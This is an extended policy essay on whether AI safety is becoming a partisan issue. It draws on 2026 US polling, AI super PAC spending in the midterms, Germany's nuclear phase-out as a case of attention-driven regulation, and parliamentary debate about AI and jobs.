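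Having one party as the main champion can help a law pass where that party controls the legislature and the governor's office, but it makes the law less durable once the other party wins. The climate evidence suggests that a respected Republican sponsor would help more than another Democratic one, even if the Republican asks for some changes to the bill. It doesn't imply that Democrats should keep quiet, since a risk that no leader mentions may get no law at all. The same reasoning would apply with the parties reversed, although Merkley and Stecula's evidence concerns scepticism about climate change and doesn't directly test how Democrats would react to a risk championed by Republicans.

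A party can also become identified with AI safety through a different AI issue. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects Democrats to campaign against AI and large technology companies over lost jobs, while Republicans defend their economic record. Voters who mostly hear that argument may assume that a bill on testing AI models for biological weapons risks is part of the same campaign.

### What people believe about AI and the economy

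Beliefs about AI's economic effects already followed party lines to some extent in 2023. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. According to a preprint, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, they asked whom AI would help and harm, with questions about prices, product quality, wages, hiring, and whether AI would assist or replace workers.

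*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) sorted respondents' answers with latent class analysis, a statistical method that assumes the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. The method estimates the patterns and group sizes that best fit the data, without needing respondents to be labelled in advance. It produced four groups: people who expected AI to complement workers, people who expected it to replace them, sceptics who doubted AI's promised effects, and people who were uncertain.

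People who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to support heavy AI regulation, taxes on automation and restrictions on immigration. Those who saw AI as a threat generally preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. These beliefs also predicted how people voted and divided them along existing party lines. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that the researchers concluded politicians could easily exploit these differences.

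This survey shows that beliefs and party are correlated, but not which one caused the other. A clerk may fear being replaced because of the job itself, because a favourite politician warned about it, or because of a distrust of large companies that also explains the clerk's vote. *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the same team, with about 6,000 people, on how people weigh AI's benefits, such as lower prices, against its harms, such as lost jobs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what voters care about than of where their party differences come from.

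The party alignment seen in 2023 may not last. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), citing Pew Research Center surveys, reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2023, but that the parties were level by 2025. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* notes that no existing dataset follows beliefs about AI at work over time. Magistro plans to fill this gap with four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months. A shift in beliefs soon after party leaders take new positions would be better evidence that people follow party cues than a single survey can give.

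### Cues or real disagreement

This account may overstate the influence of party leaders. Republicans and Democrats disagree about taxes, business and the role of government for their own reasons, and an AI regulator touches all of these. A conservative who opposes a licensing system for AI models may dislike licensing systems in general. On this view, leaders notice an existing division and say what their voters already think.

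The early state laws partly support the objection. Before AI became a major party issue, legislators already split over reporting duties and government capacity, much as they do over other regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys in 2022 and 2023, found the same pattern among local officials. Republicans and Democrats had fairly similar views of what AI would do, but Republicans were consistently less willing to regulate it, which looks like a disagreement over values. Yet a majority of Republican officials had come to support regulating AI by 2023, so their general dislike of regulation didn't settle the question.

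In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) tested whether American conservatives' doubts about climate change and evolution come from political leaders or from deeper beliefs such as religion. Conservatives are more likely than liberals to doubt both, although scientists broadly agree on both. If the doubts come from leaders, conservatives who follow the news closely should doubt more, because they hear more of what leaders say. If the doubts come from deeper beliefs, following the news should make little difference. Tesler found the first pattern for climate change and the second for evolution. Conservatives' views on climate also varied with the amount of partisan messaging over time, between countries and in an experiment.

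Attentive conservatives may also have learned more about what climate policy would cost, which would give them their own reason to oppose a carbon tax. But Tesler was measuring doubt about whether the planet is warming, and cues better explain why people would change their minds about that fact as well as the policy.

Party cues in ordinary news seem weaker than these results might suggest. In *The effect of real news party cues*, Skytte tested versions of 70 real articles about political proposals, with and without the party cues, on 12,177 Americans. The cues mostly had modest effects on opinion. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes two further experiments in which people relied less on party cues when they had information about the policy itself. Encouraging them to think harder did not have this effect.

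Skytte's experiment probably understates the effect of party cues over many years. A single article gives readers little exposure, and those who already know the parties' positions on a familiar issue have the cue even when the article omits it. Few readers will know which party supports a particular AI testing rule, so the first clear cues could have a larger effect on that issue. But the policy information experiments suggest that explaining the rule plainly early on could weaken that effect.

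Values and cues are best treated as parts of the same process. In the HPV experiment, people with different values became more divided even when given balanced information, so the disagreement was real, but whether it grew or vanished depended on the values the experts appeared to hold. For AI, this makes disagreement over a regulator's powers likely whatever anyone says, and such disagreement is legitimate because voters should decide how much government does. But Republicans' and Democrats' values give them no reason to disagree about whether a model can help an amateur produce a pathogen. If they begin to disagree about that, half the country will discount a testing body's results before reading them, and legislators from that half will have good electoral reasons to narrow the body's discretion or cut its budget.

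## How far AI safety has become a partisan issue

In 2026 most supporters of both American parties wanted AI companies to test their models before release, but Democrats had become much more worried about AI than Republicans. AI safety can therefore look partisan in one poll and not in another, depending on what each measures. Someone can worry about AI without supporting a particular rule, support the rule without trusting either party to write it, and hold these views without basing their vote on them.

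Several polls broke their results down by party. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the Associated Press-NORC Center's interviews with 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), gives the party figures from an Ipsos poll of registered voters for Reuters, conducted over six days ending on 5 October.

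The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,007 likely voters for a June report, which Cawley (2026) summarised in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*. AIPI has a stake in the results because it argues for public oversight to prevent catastrophic risks from AI, and its sister organisation campaigns for legislation (AI Policy Institute, *New Polling*, 2026). *Trump and AI* (2026) gives further results from 1,007 likely voters questioned on 15–16 September. It does not name the pollster, but its description of the method closely resembles AIPI's.

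| Opinion | Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release should be mandatory | AIPI, June | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Safety should come before innovation | Unnamed pollster, September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
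| The risks of AI are very serious | Economist/YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy | Unnamed pollster, September | 4% | 40% | 36 |

### Who is worried

Republicans were more worried than Democrats in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, the reverse of the current gap. Pew asked a different question, so the exact size of the shift can't be calculated, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

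*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which followed American workers over time using Gallup's workforce panel, also suggests a recent change. It found no clear party difference through 2025 in how workers rated the risk of losing their job to AI, but a gap of 4.2 points had opened by the first quarter of 2026. Democrats also used AI more often at work. Differences in education accounted for most of the gap in use, but not for the gap in beliefs about job loss.

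The timing fits the account of party cues, since a Republican president was promoting AI throughout this period. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people tend to worry less about the country's problems when their own party is in charge. In Ipsos (2026), a poll from August, 42 per cent of Republicans thought the country was heading in the right direction, compared with 2 per cent of Democrats. Some Republicans may worry less about AI for this reason, in which case the gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

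The parties agree more about the danger than about what to give up to reduce it. A Politico poll in September found that 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep the lead over countries such as China, as Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report a similar division in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment.

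Disagreement about China reflects legitimate differences in priorities, and it matters much more for a slowdown than for a testing rule. The 24-point gap in the YouGov result is more troubling for expert regulators because it concerns how serious the risk is. But respondents could take "the risks of AI" to mean lost jobs or polluted air just as easily as an engineered virus, so the gap doesn't show that the parties disagree about the dangers a testing body would examine.

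### Which rules they support

AIPI found hardly any party difference on specific rules. Besides mandatory tests, 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch, and 84 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans thought companies should not build powerful AI until they could control it. Reuters/Ipsos asked about stricter government regulation in general and found a 19-point gap between the parties.

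The difference is probably due in part to AIPI's choice of questions, since few people object to an off switch but many conservatives dislike the sound of "stricter government regulation". The polls were also four months apart, and Trump publicly attacked people who warn about AI in between. If a single pollster asked both questions on the same day, the results could separate these explanations.

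Poll results also depend on which alternative to regulation respondents are offered. In AIPI's February poll of eight states with competitive Senate races, 81 per cent preferred "guardrails" and 6 per cent preferred no regulation. In September, Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters across the country whether government needed to regulate AI or should leave it to the free market; 64 per cent chose regulation and 26 per cent chose the market. Large majorities favoured rules in both polls, but opposition was about four times as high when the alternative was described as the free market rather than as no regulation.

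Support for a mandatory test also doesn't show who voters think should decide whether a model has passed. Voters may divide once a bill proposes an agency with a budget, as the state legislators in Jacobson and colleagues' survey did over government expertise in AI. The 72 per cent support for tests among Republicans is good evidence that a politician of either party can vote for a testing rule without angering most supporters, but weaker evidence that voters would support a powerful regulator.

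### Whom they trust

Two September polls seemed to contradict each other about which party voters trusted on AI. In *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, Rothschild (2026) reports that the New York Times and Siena found Republicans ahead by 42 to 40 per cent. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats.

Sampling error could account for a good part of this. The margin that pollsters publish, typically about 3 points, applies to one party's share. The margin on a lead is larger, because a person who moves from one party to the other changes both shares. If *a* and *b* are the two shares and *n* is the number of people in a simple random sample, then at the usual 95 per cent level:

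margin on the lead ≈ 1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n*)

If a poll of 1,000 respondents puts Republicans at 42% and Democrats at 40%, the 95% margin of error on the Republican lead is 5.6 points. The result is therefore also compatible with a Democratic lead of three points.

Events may have moved opinion as well. Rasmussen began interviewing on 16 September, the day after the Times published its poll. That week, Trump was attacking AI "doomers" online and the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But AP-NORC found the parties almost level again the following week, which counts against a lasting swing to the Democrats.

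The AP-NORC poll also best explains why the lead is so unstable. Respondents could say they trusted neither party, and 39 per cent did. Only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans. Just half of each party's supporters preferred their own party on AI. In the Times poll, 82 per cent picked a party, so many of them probably had only a weak preference that a slightly different question could reverse.

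In the same Times poll, Democrats led on every issue except AI, usually by 7 points or more, including on the economy and immigration. This suggests that voters had not simply extended their general party preference to AI. Voters were also more divided by age than the national figures suggest. Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30.

Trump is a much stronger cue than either party. *Trump and AI* shows the widest party gap of any poll here, mostly because 86 per cent of Democrats disapproved of his AI policy. Among Republicans, 77 per cent approved of his performance as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 per cent had no opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said his administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough. A Republican legislator who supports safety rules is therefore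 contradicting the president on a subject where many Republican voters are undecided.

### Whether they vote on it

Polls differ widely on how much AI mattered to American voters. In October, the Times and Siena asked voters to name, in their own words, the most important issue for their vote, and under 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres. Reuters/Ipsos found that 3 per cent considered AI the country's most important problem, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

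Most of the difference comes from the questions. A voter can name only one most important issue, and for most people the economy or democracy comes first. The exit poll mentioned AI to voters, who could call any number of things a major factor. It also combined AI with data centres, so a person angry about electricity bills counted the same as one afraid of losing control of AI. Neither figure measures how many people would have voted differently if the candidates had swapped positions on AI, which is what a legislator wants to know.

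Small groups of voters can still affect elections. Hashim and colleagues point out that gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, but the most committed supporters of each can swing a close race.

### How companies and campaigners acquired party labels

The two largest campaign networks tried not to align with either party. Both run super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state rules. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, whose non-profit arm received $40 million from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

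The industry and safety networks both sought champions in each party, as the climate evidence would suggest. This led to an odd contest in Florida's 25th district, where the industry network supported the Democrat and the safety network supported the Republican.

Newer groups wanted the opposite. According to Gage, Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, run by Democratic strategists, are trying to make AI money a political liability and Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. If they succeed, voters will have a clear party cue on AI for the first time. Democratic candidates would gain an attractive campaign theme, and Republicans who favour testing rules would find it harder to argue that they were not helping Democrats.

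Anthropic's partisan label comes more from its conflict with the Trump administration than from its donations. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The dispute was about who controls a military tool rather than about testing models for dangerous abilities, but it put the company best known for supporting safety rules in opposition to a Republican government.

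Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a regulatory plan in November, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Here the phrase means that a leading company wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, and legislators should check any company's proposal for such rules. But the charge is also an effective signal to Republicans, because those who accept it can dismiss the plan without considering whether the danger it addresses is real.

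Positions on AI safety do not always follow party lines. Elon Musk, the largest donor of the midterms and an ally of Republican candidates, had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both want federal action on AI. Leading the Future itself spent $200,000 supporting a Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Money and results in the 2026 midterms

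Groups that favour regulation outspent the industry's side. Gage, using the news site Transformer's tracker, puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups in favour of strict rules and $27.9 million from groups opposed. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 congressional races. Much of the money on both sides came from people who build or finance AI, so the campaign was partly a fight within the industry.

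The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. The industry network Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the network did not get a friendlier member of Congress, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

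Leading the Future's largest expenditure in the November elections was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Other candidates the network backed lost House races in Montana and North Carolina, and most of its winners were in safe seats. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, but the Republicans it backed mostly lost. A candidate's party predicted the result better than support from either network did.

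By Gage's count, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed eleven candidates, all of whom lost. The count covers ten people, because both groups targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted and he is included twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in an election in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If each of the nine already had an 80 per cent chance of losing, and the races were independent, all nine would have lost about 13 per cent of the time (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). The chance would be higher in a national wave, which moves many races in the same direction. Gage rightly warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from the effect of the wave.

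Another reason the two big networks' advertisements are a poor test of voters' views on AI is that they largely avoided mentioning it, as Curi (2026) notes in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. But Democratic candidates in more than 130 races for federal office or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*. Republicans used the theme too. A Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats over their links to data centres, and Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

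### What the Democratic victory changes

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the result made strong federal legislation much more likely. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI a larger role, attributing the Democratic victories partly to voters' anxiety about technology. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thinks anger over data centres helped the Democrats. The accounts differ less than they seem to, because an issue can add a few votes in many places without being anybody's main reason for voting.

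Hashim's forecast rests partly on the seat count. On the morning after the election, Democrats looked likely to hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Hashim expects some to do so after such a defeat, and also expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs. The results don't really show that those super PACs had become harmless, because most Republicans lost regardless of who supported them. But legislators act on what they believe an election showed, so they may fear the super PACs less anyway.

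Getting the president's signature is the harder part. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which by Hashim's figures would require the votes of 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim suggests that Trump might sign a strong bill if he blames his advisers for the defeat. Even then, the law would need Republican support to survive the next Republican majority, and the midterms removed several candidates who might have provided it. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) had already predicted in October that the industry network would adopt a much more partisan plan for 2028.

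Democrats also disagree with one another. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes progressives who want moratoriums and protection for workers, and business-friendly members who prefer to pace AI development and negotiate local benefits from data centres. Others would start with disclosure rules that California and New York already have, and a separate group supports independent audits of frontier models. One party insider said, "There is no plan." These divisions could delay a safety law even if Democrats had a large majority, particularly if members insist on combining audits with a tax or a building ban.

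### Britain, Germany and other countries

A survey in seven countries found little sign that opinion on AI rules follows the left–right divide. In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave control to government or to companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Putting safety first raised the chance that people would choose a proposal by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. People who thought AI was risky cared more about safety, but people on the left and right wanted much the same kind of regulation.

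The American result is compatible with the party gaps of autumn 2026. The proposals were not attributed to a party, and a question about left and right can miss a division between people who like Trump and people who don't. The survey also predates the Hugging Face break-in and the midterm campaign.

British and German politicians therefore started 2026 with voters who were not already divided over safety rules, although Germany alone cannot represent the EU. Their parties could still create a division or avoid one. In April, *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, an opinion piece for a Labour audience on LabourList, described opposition to AI from environmentalists, artists and parents, groups that do not all vote the same way. It urged the government to spread AI's economic benefits and protect workers instead of copying American efforts to resist the technology.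 It gave less weight to a party split than to the risk that ministers would react to one public grievance about AI after another.

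## How public attention changes which AI risks are regulated

Ministers who react to one grievance after another will mostly regulate the harms that voters can see. A harm easily attracts attention when it is recent, reporters can interview its victims, and it is clear who caused it. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a cycle, familiar from cars, television and the internet, in which advocates promise wide benefits, problems accumulate, the public demands action, and policymakers respond to the documented harm. This cycle doesn't prompt policymakers to act on dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet.

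Specialists often rank risks by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots contribute to the deaths of 50 teenagers every year, and that AI also creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an engineered epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The epidemic's expected toll is 100 deaths a year, twice that of the chatbots. But the teenagers' parents would be in the newspapers every month, while there is a 98 per cent chance (0.999²⁰) that no such epidemic happens in 20 years, so a minister's whole career could pass without one.

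A law to protect teenagers from AI could be excellent. But when such laws use up the time, staff and goodwill that a legislature has for AI, and leave rarer or slower dangers without rules, regulation matches the risks less well.

### Germany's nuclear exit

A single nuclear accident can make a rare danger more visible than a common one. Germans had protested against nuclear sites since the 1970s, and fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster strengthened the opposition. A government of Social Democrats and Greens later negotiated a plan to close every reactor by 2022, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives, in some cases into the 2030s.

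On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Merkel's government announced a moratorium three days later, according to BASE, Germany's federal office for nuclear waste safety. An estimated 250,000 people joined protests across Germany in the following weeks.

The German government asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of technical experts, reviewed how well the country's nuclear plants would withstand extreme events. According to the Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*, the panel reported on 16 May that the plants appeared better prepared than Fukushima for floods and power failures. The other body was an ethics commission that included a cardinal, a bishop and the sociologist Ulrich Beck. On 30 May it recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. According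 to Clean Energy Wire's *Looking back*, parliament passed the phase-out law a month later with over 80 per cent of members in favour, and the Left Party objected only because it wanted a faster exit. Eight reactors never restarted, and the last three closed in April 2023.

In *Germany's energy transition* (2011), the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply accepted that Fukushima had changed people's perception of nuclear risk, not the risk itself. People had watched a technologically advanced country struggle for weeks to control its reactors. But the commission also questioned the risk estimates, because engineers calculate the chance of an accident from assumptions, such as the greatest height a tsunami can reach, and the tsunami at Fukushima was higher than assumed.

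Some members thought that nobody could put a limit on the damage from a nuclear disaster, so it was wrong in principle to weigh that risk against others. Others wanted to compare nuclear power with coal, wind and other energy sources by the probability and extent of damage. Both groups agreed that reactors should run only until less risky sources could replace them. They also warned that Germany could not simply burn more fossil fuel instead.

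### What replaced the reactors

Germany burned more fossil fuel than it would have if the closed reactors had kept running. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated how much more by training a machine learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017, including electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and the features of each power plant. The model predicted each plant's hourly output with and without the closures, and the difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect. They used this method because wind and solar power were growing and fuel prices were changing, which would have made a comparison of the years before and after 2011 misleading.

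On average, the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 terawatt-hours more than it otherwise would have, net imports 10.2 more and gas 8.3 more. Using published estimates of how emissions from particular plants affect health, Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They valued each life at $7.9 million, so these deaths make up most of the total estimated cost.

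| Effect of the closures | Cost per year (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less waste | −0.2 |
| Total (items are rounded) | 12.2 |

The size of the total is less certain than its direction. A second method, based on pollution monitors near the plants, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion, half the first estimate, but it covered fewer pollutants and only people living within 20 kilometres. Valuing a life at $3 million would reduce the total to $6.4 billion. The published version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) puts the cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution.

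New renewable power more than filled the gap left by Germany's nuclear exit. But the exit still had a cost, according to the environmental news site Grist, because the same wind and solar power would have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. The exit may also have encouraged Germany to build renewables faster. When Jarvis and colleagues allowed for this, their estimate of the annual cost fell only to $10.4 billion. Mark Delucchi, a research scientist at Berkeley, told Grist that their study focused too narrowly on a fairly obvious question.

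The study's low value for accidents and waste deserves more suspicion, because a nuclear disaster is so rare that any estimate of its probability is rough. Jarvis and colleagues therefore asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the exit. Over the 21 years they assumed it would affect, the cost comes to about $250 billion, and high estimates for Fukushima are around $750 billion:

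break-even probability = 250 / 750 ≈ 0.33

Research puts the chance of an accident on Fukushima's scale, somewhere in the world, at 50 per cent every 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so even using the pessimistic figure of 60 years, the chance of such an accident in Germany over the 21 years was roughly 1 per cent.

The ethics commission would reply that a reasonable person need not rank risks by expected harm, and that nobody has the right to impose an unlimited disaster on others. It also objected to leaving future generations with waste for short-term gains. These are serious arguments, and no sum of money settles them. But people living near coal plants hadn't agreed to the pollution either, and the commission's own rule required replacing nuclear power with something less risky. Closing eight reactors at once is hard to defend under that rule, which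 closing coal plants first would have satisfied.

German voters still supported the policy in 2015, when 81 per cent backed it in a survey cited in *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022). The paper suggests that one reason is that an illness or death is hard to trace to a particular power station. Fukushima's evacuees, by contrast, were easy to connect with a reactor.

Substitution could cause similar problems in AI. If a regulator withdrew a model after a widely reported accident, some users might switch to an untested one, and any resulting harm would be harder to trace to the withdrawal.

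### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Public attention to AI has so far gone mainly to everyday harms. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, given between January 2023 and April 2026, for terms related to AI and automation. They then used a language model to pick out the speeches that connected AI with work. The model agreed with a human coder on 97.8 per cent of a test sample.

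AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in 2026. The share of AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Multiplying the figures for each year separates AI and work from everything else that members said about AI:

| Share of all speeches | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| Other AI topics | 0.87% | 1.13% |

Parliamentary discussion of AI and work tripled and accounted for about 60 per cent of the growth in AI debate. Attention to jobs reduced other AI topics' share of the debate, but discussion of those topics still grew. The study can't show whether safety received more or less attention, because "other AI topics" could mean anything from defence to hospital software.

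Job loss and insecure incomes made up 53.1 per cent of what members said about AI as a threat to work, even though its effects on employment were unsettled. A harm can evidently attract politicians before anyone has measured it, if it suits a cause they already have. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Although research links support for radical-right parties to workers exposed to automation, these parties mostly described AI as an opportunity because they preferred to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind. The largest topic among calls for regulation and restriction was protection for copyright, creative work and the media, a much older dispute.

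In October 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. Sanders had campaigned against corporate power for decades and was now applying the same argument to AI.

### When everyday harms help frontier safety

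Frontier safety rules deal with different dangers from those that American candidates campaigned on in 2026, and the usual remedies overlap only in part.

| Concern | What voters notice | Typical remedy | What the remedy misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Redundancies and fewer vacancies | Retraining, limits on replacing workers | What a model can help a criminal do |
| Data centres | Electricity bills and construction | Limits on building, separate power tariffs | Models trained in existing or foreign centres |
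| Children and chatbots | Harmful conversations | Age checks, crisis protocols | Dangerous use by adults |
| Frontier risks | Very little before an accident | Tests before release, incident reports | Most everyday harms |

Of the public's concerns about AI, child safety is probably the closest to frontier safety, because a regulator that checks how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager needs the power to access the model and staff who can test it. It could use the same powers and staff to look for other dangers. A data-centre moratorium might slow the training of powerful models, but it would not distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

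The Senate's defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 is the clearest case of everyday concerns helping frontier safety. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had long campaigned for children's safety online, first negotiated a shorter moratorium with an exemption for child-safety laws. She then abandoned the deal, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children, and joined Democrats in moving to strike the whole provision. The vote also left California and New York free to enact their frontier safety laws later that year, which address risks such as engineered pathogens.

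Opponents can break up such a coalition by giving its most popular members what they want. In his executive order against state AI laws, Trump also called for a federal law to override them, but told officials to exempt state rules on child safety and most of those on data-centre infrastructure. He made no exception for frontier safety. Such a law would have let parents and people living near data centres keep their protections, leaving frontier safety campaigners to fight without these allies.

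Displacement is harder to prove, because there is little record of why a bill never got a hearing. A legislature with plenty of staff and several bills in progress can evidently avoid it. Two weeks after enacting its frontier law, SB 53, California enacted a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Congress passes far fewer laws, so a popular bill on children or electricity prices is more likely to displace a testing bill there, unless its sponsors combine the two.

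### What experts can miss

All this assumes that the experts' ranking of risks is the better one. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) points out that officials who need advice on AI tend to ask academics and business leaders who have developed it or invested in it. Such people may know a lot about what a model can do but very little about living on benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully used automated methods to reclaim welfare payments, did serious harm to people who were least able to bear it. Someone ranking AI risks by the number of people they could kill would have put it near the bottom. Public anger is a reasonable way to find such mistakes in the experts' ranking.

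Governments also ask for the public's views through consultations. Aaronson and Moreno examined three of them, in Australia, Colombia and the United States, and found little evidence that the comments changed policy. The US consultation was about whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download and modify. It had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions and received 326 responses. Colombia allowed just over a week for comments on its national AI plan and received 73. It published the final version six days after the deadline, with the draft's structure and content intact. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the document did not identify any changes.

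These consultations were a poor guide to public opinion. More than half of Colombia's respondents were academics, and people who respond to consultations tend to follow policy closely already. A government that ignores the responses isn't necessarily ignoring the public, but it also can't claim to have learned what ordinary people worry about. Many citizens seem to expect little from consultations. On average across the OECD's member countries, mostly rich democracies, only 32 per cent of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions given in one.

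Australia made more effort to consult the public. It took comments for two months in 2023, received 510 submissions and held a virtual town hall with 345 participants. The inquiry into Robodebt reported during the same period, which may have encouraged people to take part. The government then published a response that linked particular concerns to particular measures. Its main concession to submissions asking for specialised oversight was a temporary expert advisory group, which operated until September 2024.

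## When elected politicians take decisions back from experts

Australia's advisory group on AI was easy to disband because it had no authority. Experts with legal powers are harder to set aside, because politicians must change the law, replace the experts or bypass them to take decisions back. Whether politicians want decisions back depends on how much the experts know and how far the experts' aims differ from their own.

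### What a legislature gains and loses by delegating

The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) treats these as the two sides of a trade-off. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran formally modelled this trade-off for the US Congress in *Delegating Powers* (1999). A simplified version of their model takes only a few lines of algebra.

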